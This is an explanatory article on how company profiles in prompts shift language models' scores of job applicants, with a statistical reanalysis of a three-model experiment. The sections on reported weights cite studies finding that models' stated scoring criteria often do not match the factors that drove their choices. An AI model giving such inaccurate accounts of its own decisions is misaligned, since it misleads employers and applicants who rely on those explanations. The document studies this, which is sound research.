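# How employer context changes language models' scores of job applicants, and how to test for it

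## How language models score applicants, and what context they are given

In résumé screening, an employer reduces a large number of applications to a shortlist. Recruiters have long done this by reading the applications, with help from software that searches for keywords. Many now use a large language model (LLM) for part of this work. An LLM, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, generates text in reply to text. The model takes a job description and a résumé and returns a judgment of the applicant, often a score out of 100.

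Employers can give the model organisational context as well as the job description. Organisational context is anything in the prompt (the text sent to the model) about the employer or its hiring conditions, such as its size, culture, industry or selectivity. Suppose a recruiter has a model score a batch of résumés, then adds a paragraph about the company and has it score the same batch again. Any change in the model's judgments that the paragraph causes is a context effect. The change might match how a good recruiter would use the same information, or it might be a bias the employer never asked for, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

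SHRM, a professional association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. Overall, 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among those with at least 5,000 employees. The main text gives the sample size as 1,908 people, but the methodology gives 1,722. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses of AI. The survey counted AI of every kind, so the share of employers that score applicants with a language model is probably smaller than 27%, by an unknown amount.

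### One screening call

A call is one request to a model and the reply to it. The request usually starts with an instruction. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) asked three models to act as a company's head of talent acquisition, score ten attached résumés out of 100, and explain how they had divided up the points. The job description comes next and gives the duties and requirements, and sometimes the location and pay. A company profile describing the employer may follow, and the résumé comes last. The model processes all of this as one text and generates a reply, and the recruiter or software takes the score from it.

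The reply can take several forms. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six of them on 210 résumés, 14 jobs and four models:

- a yes-or-no decision
- a grade on an ordered scale
- a numerical score
- a separate assessment of each qualification
- a choice between two applicants
- a ranking of a whole list

Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. This is expected, because a yes-or-no decision changes only when an applicant crosses the cutoff. When the model chose between two applicants, its pick depended on the order in which the résumés appeared.

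An employer can avoid the order problem by having the model score each résumé in a separate call. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes this method and compares the two scores afterwards, so neither score can depend on who else was in the prompt. Varshney and Ganuthula instead put ten résumés into one chat. A separate run or chat is called a session, and the number of résumés in a session matters because a chance swing in that session can affect all of their scores.

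Software can add employer details to the scoring prompt automatically. Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hiring with LLMs*, built a system in which HR staff upload documents containing the company's hiring criteria. The software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the job query, into a list of numbers. It uses these lists to measure each passage's similarity to the query, then copies passages above a set threshold into the prompt. Compared with a single call to the same model, the system reduced the average error against HR professionals' ratings from 1.26 to 1.05 with GPT-4o and from 1.08 to 0.90 with DeepSeek-V3. But the system also split the work among several model-based components, including one that extracted the résumé's contents before scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the company documents.

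Uploaded criteria are instructions, such as "give extra credit for this certificate", while a company profile only describes the employer, so the model has to infer what the description implies for hiring. Most of the uncertainty about context effects comes from that inference.

The score is also only one step in a longer process. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) criticize the use of a single "match score" for several different decisions. They distinguish qualification (evidence that a person meets job-related criteria), preference (willingness on either side), and selection (filtering that materially affects who gets access to a job). A screening score is supposed to measure qualification, but a company profile can add the employer's preferences to it without anyone having decided that they belong there.

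### Fit with the job and fit with the organisation

Personnel psychologists debated employer-specific hiring long before language models existed. They distinguish job fit, the match between a person's knowledge, skills and abilities and the demands of the work, from organisation fit, the match between a person and the employer as a whole, usually in values and goals. In *Perceived Applicant Fit*, Kristof-Brown (2000) found that recruiters also make this distinction. They relied more on knowledge and skills when judging job fit and more on values and personality when judging organisation fit, and each judgment separately helped predict whom they recommended.

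Organisation fit is a poor predictor of job performance. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, pooled 172 studies and found that overall performance had a correlation of 0.20 with job fit and 0.07 with organisation fit (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The employer's intent to hire had a correlation of 0.67 with job fit and 0.61 with organisation fit. So employers gave organisation fit nearly as much weight as job fit, although it predicted performance far less well. Organisation fit was more strongly correlated with other things an employer might care about, such as job satisfaction (0.44) and commitment to the organisation (0.51).

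The same analysis gives a reason to doubt recruiters' sense of fit. People's direct ratings of how well an applicant fitted the organisation correlated at 0.70 with intent to hire, but the correlation was 0.18 when researchers calculated fit by comparing separate measures of the person and the organisation, though only three studies did this. An older study, *Recruiter Perceptions of Applicant Fit* (Bretz, Rynes and Gerhart, 1993), suggests what recruiters base their impressions on. When recruiters explained what made someone a good fit, they mostly named relevant coursework or experience, or qualities that any employer would like, such as being articulate. They named their own firm's particular values or strategy much less often.

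It can still be legitimate for a score to depend on the employer. Billsberry and Vleugels (2023), in *A Consolidation of Competing Logics on Selecting for Fit*, argue that the usual idea of organisation fit confuses matching the employer's values, goals and ways of working with matching the kind of people who already work there. They call the second kind interpersonal fit, and it brings personality, lifestyle and demographic background into the assessment. They would let employers screen for organisation fit, but only on attributes specified in advance and shown to matter for performance. They would then base the final hiring decision on job fit, and leave interpersonal fit until the person has started work.

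Their worry has some experimental support. In a 2005 study they cite, by Petersen and Dietz, participants selected fewer foreign applicants after being advised to keep the workforce homogeneous. A company profile that praises a "close-knit team of like-minded people" could plausibly have a similar effect on a model's scores. Billsberry and Vleugels concede that job fit has a fairness problem too, because people from privileged backgrounds have had better chances to acquire the qualifications that employers reward.

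It can make sense for the ranking of two applicants to change with the employer. For example, Morgan and Ellis both apply to be a product manager. Morgan has spent eight years at a large software company, taking one product through formal reviews with teams in several countries. Ellis has spent three years at two tiny firms, interviewing users, writing specifications, answering support calls and learning whatever else the work required. A startup with nine staff and no training programme can reasonably put Ellis first, while a multinational whose product managers spend much of their time getting agreement across offices can reasonably prefer Morgan. Much of this is job fit, because the two posts share a title and perhaps a job description, and the company profile describes duties that the description left out.

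Now suppose both firms require SQL, a language for querying databases, for the job. Park knows SQL and Quinn doesn't, and they are otherwise equal. Park should rank first at both firms, and a paragraph about how much the startup values curious people is no reason to reverse the order. If two applicants differ only in their names, neither employer has a reason to rank one above the other.

### Three causes of a changed score

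When adding a company profile changes a score, the model may be responding to relevant information in the profile, as with Morgan and Ellis. If so, applicants whose experience suits the employer should gain on those whose experience doesn't. The change is a reordering if it alters the applicants' ranking. If everyone's score rises by about the same amount, which is a level shift, the profile has raised scores without making the model better at identifying who suits the firm.

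Random variation between runs is another possible cause. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a 72 in one session and a 76 in the next. An employer can measure this variation only by repeating the identical call. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, draws on earlier work by Rhea and colleagues to distinguish between giving an applicant the same score each time and keeping the applicants in the same order. Small variations are most likely to change the order when applicants' scores are close. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models were also worse at choosing the better-qualified person as the two résumés became more alike.

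The remaining cause is that models respond to irrelevant text. Whatever a company profile says about the company, it makes the prompt longer and can change where the job description and résumé sit within it. Varshney and Ganuthula cite research from 2023 in which models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, and performed worse when the input included irrelevant information. Those models are several generations old and newer ones may be less affected, but the possibility needs testing each time. Résumés raise the same problem. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* changes how a résumé presents its contents without changing the applicant's competence, then checks whether the decision reverses. Webster describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial personality-prediction tools, whose results were unstable under changes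 as trivial as a different file format.

Averaging the scores from many repeated calls will smooth out random variation, but it won't remove the effect of irrelevant text, which can be the same on every call. If a longer prompt always lowers an applicant's score by three points, the average of a hundred calls will be three points lower too. Distinguishing this effect from a response to relevant information requires a different comparison, such as with scores from a prompt that includes a passage of the same length with no bearing on hiring.

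A score that never changes can also be a bad sign. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several that looked relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives nearly every applicant the same score will show no context effect or demographic gap, but it will be useless for screening.

### Comparing scores

Studies in this area make two kinds of comparison. A within-evaluator comparison takes one model or human recruiter and compares its scores under different contexts. A between-evaluator comparison keeps the context fixed and compares different models or people. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) includes a between-evaluator comparison in which three OpenAI models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave higher average marks than GPT-5.2 or o3. These differences are a good reason to choose a model carefully, but only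 a within-evaluator comparison can show whether any of the three would score the same résumé differently for a different employer.

The usual statistical tool for the within-evaluator case is the paired t-test, which compares the average change in score with how much the changes vary from one résumé to the next. Say a model gives five résumés 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 without a company profile, and 64, 67, 76, 77 and 86 with one. The changes are 4, 2, 6, 2 and 6. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2. The test statistic is

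t = 4 / (2/√5) ≈ 4.47

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the profile made no difference on average. Here it is about 0.011, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The calculation assumes that the five changes are independent, which is doubtful if all five résumés were scored in the same session. A low p-value is evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether the model responded sensibly to the employer or only to a longer prompt.

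Analysis of variance (ANOVA) serves a similar purpose for three or more sets of scores, such as those from three models. Its statistic, F, compares the spread between the sets' averages with the spread within each set. F tends to be near 1 when the averages differ only by chance. A large F is evidence that at least one average differs from the others, but it doesn't identify which.

Cohen's d measures the size of a difference in standard deviations, and its value depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. Dividing the average change of 4 by the spread of the changes gives a d of 2.0, which is very large by the usual rules of thumb. Dividing it by the spread of the original scores, about 7.9, gives 0.5, which counts as medium. Researchers call both of these Cohen's d. The within-evaluator values that Varshney and Ganuthula report use the spread of the changes, which gives the larger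 figure here. Neither number shows whether the shortlist would change. In this example, the five applicants stay in the same order, so an employer with two interview slots would call the same two people.

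## Three models, a multinational and a startup

Varshney and Ganuthula tested Claude, GPT and Gemini for context effects in an experiment published in July 2025. They don't name the versions, so nobody can tie the results to a particular release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100 with only the job description, then with a multinational's profile added, then with a startup's profile instead. The experiment also included a shortened job description and three human recruiters.

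### The job, the employers and the prompt

The job was associate product manager in Gurgaon, a business centre near Delhi. Product managers decide what a product should do and coordinate the people who build and sell it. The job description listed duties such as gathering user requirements, planning the product roadmap, managing the backlog of work and researching the market. It also included a salary range, variable pay and a relocation allowance.

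Both employers sell software as a service, which customers use over the internet, so the industry stays the same. The multinational has offices in more than twenty locations and a clear hierarchy. It follows standardised processes, runs structured training programmes and prefers proprietary to open-source software. The startup is growing fast, with a small team in one office. Its staff report directly to executives, take on whatever responsibilities come up and mostly teach themselves, because they get little formal training. The company is willing to use open-source tools, which keep costs down and development fast.

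A model could reasonably use much of this information, but as with Morgan and Ellis, a sensible response should mostly change the order in which applicants rank. It's less obvious why either profile should raise or lower the average score of a mixed group. The two employers also differ in size, hierarchy, training, breadth of role and choice of software, so even a clear difference in scores wouldn't show which detail mattered.

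In the prompt, Varshney and Ganuthula asked for the ten scores first and then for the model's account of its criteria. They supplied no scoring scheme, so each model could use different criteria in every session. Some of the change in a score might come from that variation rather than from the employer.

Putting ten résumés in one chat adds another source of variation. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models judge 25 items per prompt, including students' short answers and possibly harmful social-media comments. When they shuffled the same items into different random batches, five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) changed 11–22% of their decisions on these two tasks, and four larger models changed 6–15%. The small models were about as accurate against human labels as when they judged one item at a time, so an employer who checked only overall accuracy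 would miss the problem.

This happens because a model writing its twelfth verdict has already read the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar edited the other items and the earlier verdicts separately, and both affected the outcome. The effect was much smaller on an easy task, inferring a review's star rating, where only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed. Judging a product manager's résumé is probably closer to the ambiguous tasks. Still, Xie and Alanwar didn't test résumés, their batches were larger than ten, and their models were probably far smaller than those Varshney and Ganuthula used.

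### Ten copies and ten different applicants

Varshney and Ganuthula collected thirty anonymised résumés from product managers. They made one set by copying a single résumé ten times and another by drawing ten different résumés at random. Each model scored both sets in three contexts, giving 60 scores per model, apparently from six chats.

The ten copies test consistency. They all describe the same person, so they should get the same score within a chat, and a change in score between chats can't come from a different mix of applicants. Identical applicants can't be ranked, though, so this set can only show whether the person's score goes up or down. Varshney and Ganuthula don't describe the person, so a reader can't judge which employer the person suits better.

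Ten copies also don't give ten independent opinions. After giving the first copy a 50, a model may stay near 50 for the rest. This is a realistic worry because when Xie and Alanwar replaced a model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7–23% of its later decisions changed.

The ten different résumés are closer to real screening, since an employer profile could help some applicants and hurt others. But Varshney and Ganuthula report only the average for each set of ten, which wouldn't show if the startup profile moved one applicant from eighth place to second.

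### How the averages moved

| Résumés | Model | No company profile | Multinational | Startup |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten copies of one | GPT | 50.5 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Ten copies of one | Gemini | 72.8 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| Ten copies of one | Claude | 69.4 | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| Ten different | GPT | 64.3 | 58.5 | 76.0 |
| Ten different | Gemini | 65.4 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Ten different | Claude | 66.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |

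The most striking change was in GPT's scores for the copied résumé, which rose by 25.6 points with the multinational profile and 27.3 with the startup profile. That is enough to take an applicant from rejection to interview under most plausible cutoffs. The two profiles describe nearly opposite workplaces, yet GPT's average scores with them were only 1.7 points apart. If GPT was responding to the content of the profiles, this applicant must have suited both firms almost equally well. It's at least as plausible that any company profile would have raised the score, or that the chat without a profile happened to produce unusually low scores.

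With ten different résumés, GPT's average score fell by 5.8 points under the multinational profile and rose by 11.7 under the startup profile. This time the two profiles produced different scores, 17.5 points apart. The effect of the multinational profile also reversed, since it had raised the copied résumé's score by more than 25 points.

These results could be consistent with each other if the copied résumé suited a multinational unusually well. Without a profile, GPT scored it 13.8 points below the average of the ten different applicants, and with the multinational profile it scored 17.6 points above their average. An employer might want a profile to reorder applicants in this way, but the scores come from separate chats, so the change could equally be a difference between chats. Scoring the copied résumé alongside the other ten, several times under each profile, would help separate these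 explanations.

Gemini's scores were steadier. The multinational profile raised its average in both sets, by 3.9 and 8.1 points, while the startup profile changed it by no more than two points. Claude's averages all changed by less than five points, but each employer profile raised the average in one set and lowered it in the other. The startup profile, for example, raised the copied résumé's average by 3.9 points and lowered the average of the different résumés by 4.7.

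The profiles also changed how far apart the models' average scores were. For the copied résumé, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 22.3 points without a profile to 10.2 with the multinational's profile and 4.5 with the startup's. For the different résumés, it grew from 2.3 points to 15.0 and 14.1, respectively. Varshney and Ganuthula suggest that a varied set of applicants can hide differences between models. An employer who compared the three models on ordinary applicants without a company profile would have found nearly equal average scores and missed the gap that appeared when a profile was added.

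### The paired tests

Varshney and Ganuthula used paired t-tests to compare each model's scores under a profile with its scores without one. In the table below, positive values mean that scores rose. (They subtracted the other way round, so their published signs are the opposite.)

| Résumés | Model and profile | Change in average | t | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten copies | GPT, multinational | +25.6 | 6.07 | <0.001 | 1.92 |
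| Ten copies | GPT, startup | +27.3 | 6.39 | <0.001 | 2.02 |
| Ten copies | Gemini, multinational | +3.9 | 2.42 | 0.038 | 0.77 |
| Ten copies | Gemini, startup | +0.8 | 0.71 | 0.498 | 0.22 |
| Ten copies | Claude, multinational | −2.9 | −1.08 | 0.309 | −0.34 |
| Ten copies | Claude, startup | +3.9 | 1.65 | 0.133 | 0.52 |
| Ten different | GPT, multinational | −5.8 | −2.88 | 0.018 | −0.91 |
| Ten different | GPT, startup | +11.7 | 5.09 | 0.001 | 1.61 |
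| Ten different | Gemini, multinational | +8.1 | 4.99 | 0.001 | 1.58 |
| Ten different | Gemini, startup | −1.8 | −0.83 | 0.428 | −0.26 |

For Claude with different résumés, Varshney and Ganuthula say only that neither change was significant.

The last column, Cohen's d, gives no evidence about the size of each effect beyond what the t statistic already gives. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that this version of d is t divided by the square root of the number of pairs. All the values in the table fit that formula, which for ten pairs means dividing t by about 3.16. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so GPT's 2.02 would be very large, but Lakens warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and recommends explaining an effect's practical consequences where possible.

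Those consequences can differ even when d is similar. GPT's scores rose by 11.7 points and Gemini's by 8.1, but d is almost the same for both because Gemini's changes varied less from one résumé to the next. The extra 3.6 points would still matter to an employer with a fixed cutoff.

The tests can also make equal changes look different. With the copied résumé, Gemini's average rose by 3.9 points for the multinational and Claude's rose by 3.9 for the startup. Only Gemini's rise was significant, so it counts as adaptation, while Claude counts as stable because its changes were too uneven for the rise to be significant.

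### How Varshney and Ganuthula read the results

Varshney and Ganuthula conclude that GPT adapts strongly to company context, Gemini partially and Claude minimally. They call GPT the strongest source of "signal", by which they mean a meaningful pattern rather than random variation. They are more ambivalent about Claude, whose steady scores might reflect a proper focus on the job's requirements or a failure to consider the employer. They suggest that Gemini's stronger response to the multinational might come from its training or architecture, though they tested neither.

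They also say that these patterns generally persisted when they replaced the copies with different résumés. The same tests were significant in both sets (both employers for GPT, only the multinational for Gemini, and neither for Claude), but the direction of the changes did not persist. The multinational profile raised GPT's scores in one set and lowered them in the other. "Adapts strongly" fairly describes how much GPT's scores moved, but it implies that they moved for a good reason, which the averages can't establish.

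Varshney and Ganuthula draw on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, here the ability to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones, from response bias, a general tendency to judge favourably or unfavourably. A level shift changes only the response bias. Varshney and Ganuthula could not measure sensitivity because they did not know in advance which applicants were qualified.

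### The weights that GPT and Claude reported

Varshney and Ganuthula base part of their case for GPT on the fact that its explanations changed along with its scores. Without a company profile, GPT's stated weights were 30% for relevant work experience, 20% for education, 20% for internships, 15% for skills and certifications, 10% for achievements and 5% for positions of responsibility. With the multinational profile, work experience fell to 25% and internships to 15%, while education and skills stayed the same. The remaining 25% went to two new categories: achievements and leadership (15%), and soft skills and extracurricular activities (10%). They interpret this as recognition that a large hierarchical company needs leadership and collaboration.

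That's a reasonable story, but the stated weights can't explain the rise in the copied résumé's score. Suppose GPT gave the résumé a mark out of 100 in each category and then took the weighted average, and suppose the profile changed only the weights. Work experience, internships and positions of responsibility each lost 5 percentage points, so 15 points of weight moved elsewhere. Even if the applicant had scored zero in all the categories that lost weight and 100 in all those that gained it, the total could have risen by at most

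0.15 × (100 − 0) = 15 points

The actual rise was 25.6. Either GPT also gave the same résumé higher marks within the categories, or it didn't calculate its scores from the weights it reported. Higher marks could be legitimate, for instance if the profile made some of the applicant's experience look more relevant. But Varshney and Ganuthula describe GPT's adaptation as a mechanical redistribution of weights, which doesn't explain the full rise.

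Claude's stated weights were 30–35% for technical skills and relevant experience, 20% for education, 15–25% for product thinking and analysis, 10–15% for soft skills and leadership, and 10–15% for cultural fit. The weight on product thinking varied by up to 10 percentage points between conditions, twice as much as GPT's weight on work experience did, yet Varshney and Ganuthula regard Claude's scheme as stable. They don't report any weights for Gemini, or GPT's weights for the startup, so GPT's weights can't be compared between the startup and the multinational.

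The percentages the model reported may not be the weights it used in any case. The prompt put the scores before the explanation, so the model may have chosen percentages to suit the scores. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well such reports match behaviour. They had GPT-4o make many choices between pairs of options, such as two breakfast cereals, and estimated from those choices how much weight it gave each attribute. In separate chats, they asked it to report its weights. On choices for which they hadn't trained it to hold particular preferences, the reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.46, which rose to 0.71 after they trained it to report weights accurately. The explanations therefore contain some information, but without that training, GPT-4o's explanations are a rough guide at best.

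Newer models have the same weakness. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between options and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model of each language model's earlier choices predicted its new choices 80% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But the language models named the attribute with the most influence in the statistical model only 61% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In a follow-up test on 314 mismatches, removing the statistical model's top attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the attribute the language model had named changed it in 36%.

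GPT's shift from 30% to 25% for work experience is therefore weak evidence that work experience counted for less in its scores. To measure that, a researcher has to vary the work experience on otherwise identical résumés and compare the scores, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does for freelancers' profiles.

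## What the three-model experiment can and cannot show

Varshney and Ganuthula's ranking of the models (GPT adapts strongly, Gemini partially, Claude minimally) comes from which of their t-tests were significant. They published enough averages and test statistics for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic, and doing so makes the ranking look much weaker.

### GPT moved in both directions

With the multinational's profile, GPT's score rose 25.6 points for the copied résumé and fell 5.8 points for the different ones. Varshney and Ganuthula count both changes as adaptation, so by their standard a model adapts whenever its scores change significantly in either direction.

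If the test's assumptions hold, the same profile had opposite effects on the two sets of résumés. The 95% confidence interval for the average change is +16 to +35 points for the copies and −10 to −1 for the different résumés, so random error is unlikely to explain the difference. Dividing each average change by its t statistic gives its standard error, the typical size of its random error. With ten pairs, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average.

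A difference between the chats is a simpler explanation for the copied résumé's change than an applicant who suited a multinational unusually well. GPT's average change for the ten different applicants was 5.8 points, with a Cohen's d of 0.91, so the standard deviation of the changes was 5.8/0.91, or about 6.4 points. The copied résumé came from the same pool of thirty product managers, yet its change was 31.4 points above the others' average, nearly five standard deviations. It's possible but hard to believe that one of the thirty was that unusual.

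### Equal changes, different labels

With the copied résumé, Varshney and Ganuthula treat Gemini's 3.9-point rise for the multinational as sensitivity to context and Claude's 3.9-point rise for the startup as stability. Claude's t statistic was 1.65, so

standard error = 3.9 / 1.65 ≈ 2.36

95% interval = 3.9 ± 2.26 × 2.36 ≈ −1.4 to +9.2

The interval includes zero, so Claude may not have responded to the startup. But it also includes 8.1, the size of Gemini's rise for the multinational, which was measured on different résumés. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too weak to reveal one. With ten pairs and changes as uneven as Claude's, a real effect would need to be about 8 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An interval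 containing only changes too small to matter to an employer, say within three points of zero, would be evidence that Claude ignores company profiles.

Makin and Orban de Xivry also warn against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. That conclusion requires a test of the difference itself, which is zero here because both rises are 3.9 points.

Comparing the models on the same profile doesn't support the ranking either. For the startup, Claude raised the copied résumé's score by 3.9 points and Gemini raised it by only 0.8. For the multinational, Gemini raised it by 3.9 points and Claude lowered it by 2.9. A direct test of that 6.8-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is some evidence that the two models responded differently to the multinational. But with this résumé, Claude's scores moved about as much as Gemini's.

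### Two misprinted p-values

Varshney and Ganuthula used analysis of variance to test whether the three models' averages differed within each context. With three groups of ten scores, a short formula converts F into a p-value:

p = (1 + 2F/27)^(−13.5)

The 27 is the number of scores (30) minus the number of groups (3). The table below shows the formula's result for every model-only F. The last column is the typical standard deviation of one model's ten scores, calculated from F and the published averages.

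| Résumés | Context | F | Published p | Recalculated p | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten copies | No profile | 10.68 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 11.6 |
| Ten copies | Multinational | 2.59 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 11.2 |
| Ten copies | Startup | 0.70 | 0.504 | 0.505 | 9.5 |
| Ten different | No profile | 0.11 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 11.0 |
| Ten different | Multinational | 4.66 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 11.1 |
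| Ten different | Startup | 3.83 | 0.344 | 0.034 | 12.4 |
| Ten different | Shortened job description | 7.70 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Five of the seven agree, allowing for rounding, and the other two are off by a factor of ten. The error in the first row doesn't affect the conclusion, since the result is significant either way. For the startup, Varshney and Ganuthula report no significant difference between the models, but an F of 3.83 gives p = 0.034, so the error changes the finding.

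The p-value of 0.344 in that case almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point. It would require an F of about 1.11, and with the published averages, each model's scores would then need a standard deviation of about 23 points. The largest that Varshney and Ganuthula report for any model is 15.5. An F of 3.83 implies a standard deviation of 12.4, which fits.

The abstract has a related error. It reports significant differences in "four of eight" model-only conditions, but the paper describes seven, and five of them meet its significance threshold of 0.1 with the corrected p-value.

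Slips like these are common. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* checked articles in leading psychology journals with software that recalculates p-values. Roughly half of the articles that reported p-values had at least one that didn't match the recalculated value, and about 13% had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion.

### Identical résumés, different scores

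The standard deviations in the table are more worrying than the misprints. Within one set of ten copies of the same applicant, a model's scores typically had a standard deviation of 9.5 to 11.6 points. Scores for ten different applicants, with the full job description, varied barely more, with a standard deviation of 11.0 to 12.4 points.

GPT's paired changes also suggest that its scores varied between copies of the same résumé. For the copied résumé and the multinational, the changes had a standard deviation of 25.6/1.92, or about 13 points. If a copy's scores in the two chats are independent, the changes should vary √2 times as much as the scores do, so the scores' standard deviation would be about 9 points. An employer with a cutoff near the average score would have accepted some copies of this résumé and rejected others.

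If the variation in the copies' scores reflects noise, differences among the ten different applicants account for only about a tenth of the variance in their scores. That estimate is very rough, because it comes from a few small sets and assumes that scores are equally noisy for every résumé. Still, a profile can't usefully reorder applicants if the scores hardly distinguish them to begin with.

Models' scores aren't always this erratic. In mid-2025, Webster submitted three résumés, with the names removed, to 13 model versions six times each, using a fresh chat every time. Across the 39 combinations of model and résumé, the median standard deviation was 2.6 points. The highest was 9.8, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on an underqualified applicant. Perhaps a model asked to score ten résumés together spreads its scores as if the résumés must differ.

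Gemini's score changes also vary less than expected. The third copy in one chat has no connection to the third copy in another, so pairing them is arbitrary. The smallest standard deviation that Varshney and Ganuthula report for any model's scores is 7.0, so changes between unrelated copies should have a standard deviation of at least about 10. For Gemini, the standard deviation of the changes was 5 for the multinational and 4 for the startup. Evidently, the copies that scored high in one context tended to score high in the next. Gemini may have scored partly by position in the list, or the contexts may have shared a chat, so that it could see its earlier scores. The copies might also have differed slightly, for example in their file names. Varshney and Ganuthula don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right, and any of the three would complicate their reading of the results.

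### One chat for each context

Varshney and Ganuthula collected 420 scores. Six evaluators (three models and three people) each scored ten résumés in seven conditions, which accounts for all 420, so no sessions were repeated. If each condition was one chat, as the prompt suggests, any difference between a chat with a profile and a chat without one could come from the profile or from variation between chats. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because each model's average also comes from a single chat.

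The t-test also assumes that the ten changes are independent, and scores from one chat aren't. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when a researcher counts repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, gives a standard formula for the cost:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of scores in a chat and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten scores and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the ten scores contain about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

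*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for correlation between scores in the same group. A group of perfectly correlated scores counts as one observation, while uncorrelated scores each count separately. But the method needs several groups, so one chat per context isn't enough to estimate how much chats differ.

Webster's audit gives some idea of how much average scores can change when the résumés and prompt stay the same. Webster ran each model in three rounds, and 13 of the 39 combinations of model and job showed a significant difference between rounds. Chance alone would produce about two. Most of the significant shifts were under four points, but o4-mini's average for a finance job fell by 7.7 points between the first and third rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average for the underqualified résumé fell by 9.1. These drops are as large as several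 of the changes that Varshney and Ganuthula attribute to company profiles.

The amount of variation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had models score student essays repeatedly and found that the chosen temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model. Varshney and Ganuthula don't report the temperature they used.

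### Twelve tests

Three models, two profiles and two sets of résumés make twelve t-tests. If no profile had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. At 0.1, the threshold Varshney and Ganuthula used for their main analyses, the chance would be 72%. They say they considered correcting for this, but the p-values they report are uncorrected.

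Holm's method is one standard correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Four results pass:

- GPT's rises for both employers with the copied résumé
- GPT's rise for the startup with different résumés
- Gemini's rise for the multinational with different résumés

GPT's 5.8-point fall for the multinational is not statistically significant, because its p-value of 0.018 is above its threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Gemini's 3.9-point rise (p = 0.038) is not significant either.

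The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, is more lenient. Under it, GPT's fall is significant. Gemini's p-value of 0.038 is still too high at the 0.05 level, where its limit is 0.025, but would be significant at the 0.1 level. The abstract cites this p-value as evidence of Gemini's partial adaptation, but Gemini's 8.1-point rise with different résumés is much stronger evidence.

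*evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, automatically applies one of these two methods to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. But neither method fixes the problem of having only one chat per context, because the four p-values that remain significant are still calculated as if the ten changes were independent.

### Signal detection without right answers

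To measure sensitivity, in the sense that signal detection theory gives the word, a researcher has to know which answers are right. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

In hiring, H would be the share of qualified applicants that the model accepts, and FA the share of unqualified applicants that it accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Sensitivity is d′, and the criterion, c, measures response bias, with a higher c meaning a stricter model.

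Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Its d′ is 1.68 and its c is 0. Then the employer adds a company profile, scores rise, and the model accepts 91% of qualified applicants and 37% of unqualified ones. Its d′ is still 1.68, but c has fallen to −0.5, so the model has become more lenient but no better at telling the two groups apart. If it had instead accepted 95% and 20%, d′ would have risen to about 2.5, and the model would have become better at telling them apart. The average score could rise by the same amount in both cases.

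Varshney and Ganuthula's applicants have no known right answers, so neither share can be calculated, and whether a change is "signal" or "noise" is a matter of interpretation. GPT's average score rose when it was given the startup's profile, and rose more when the job description was shortened. Varshney and Ganuthula call the first increase signal and the second noise, but the statistics give no basis for putting them in different categories.

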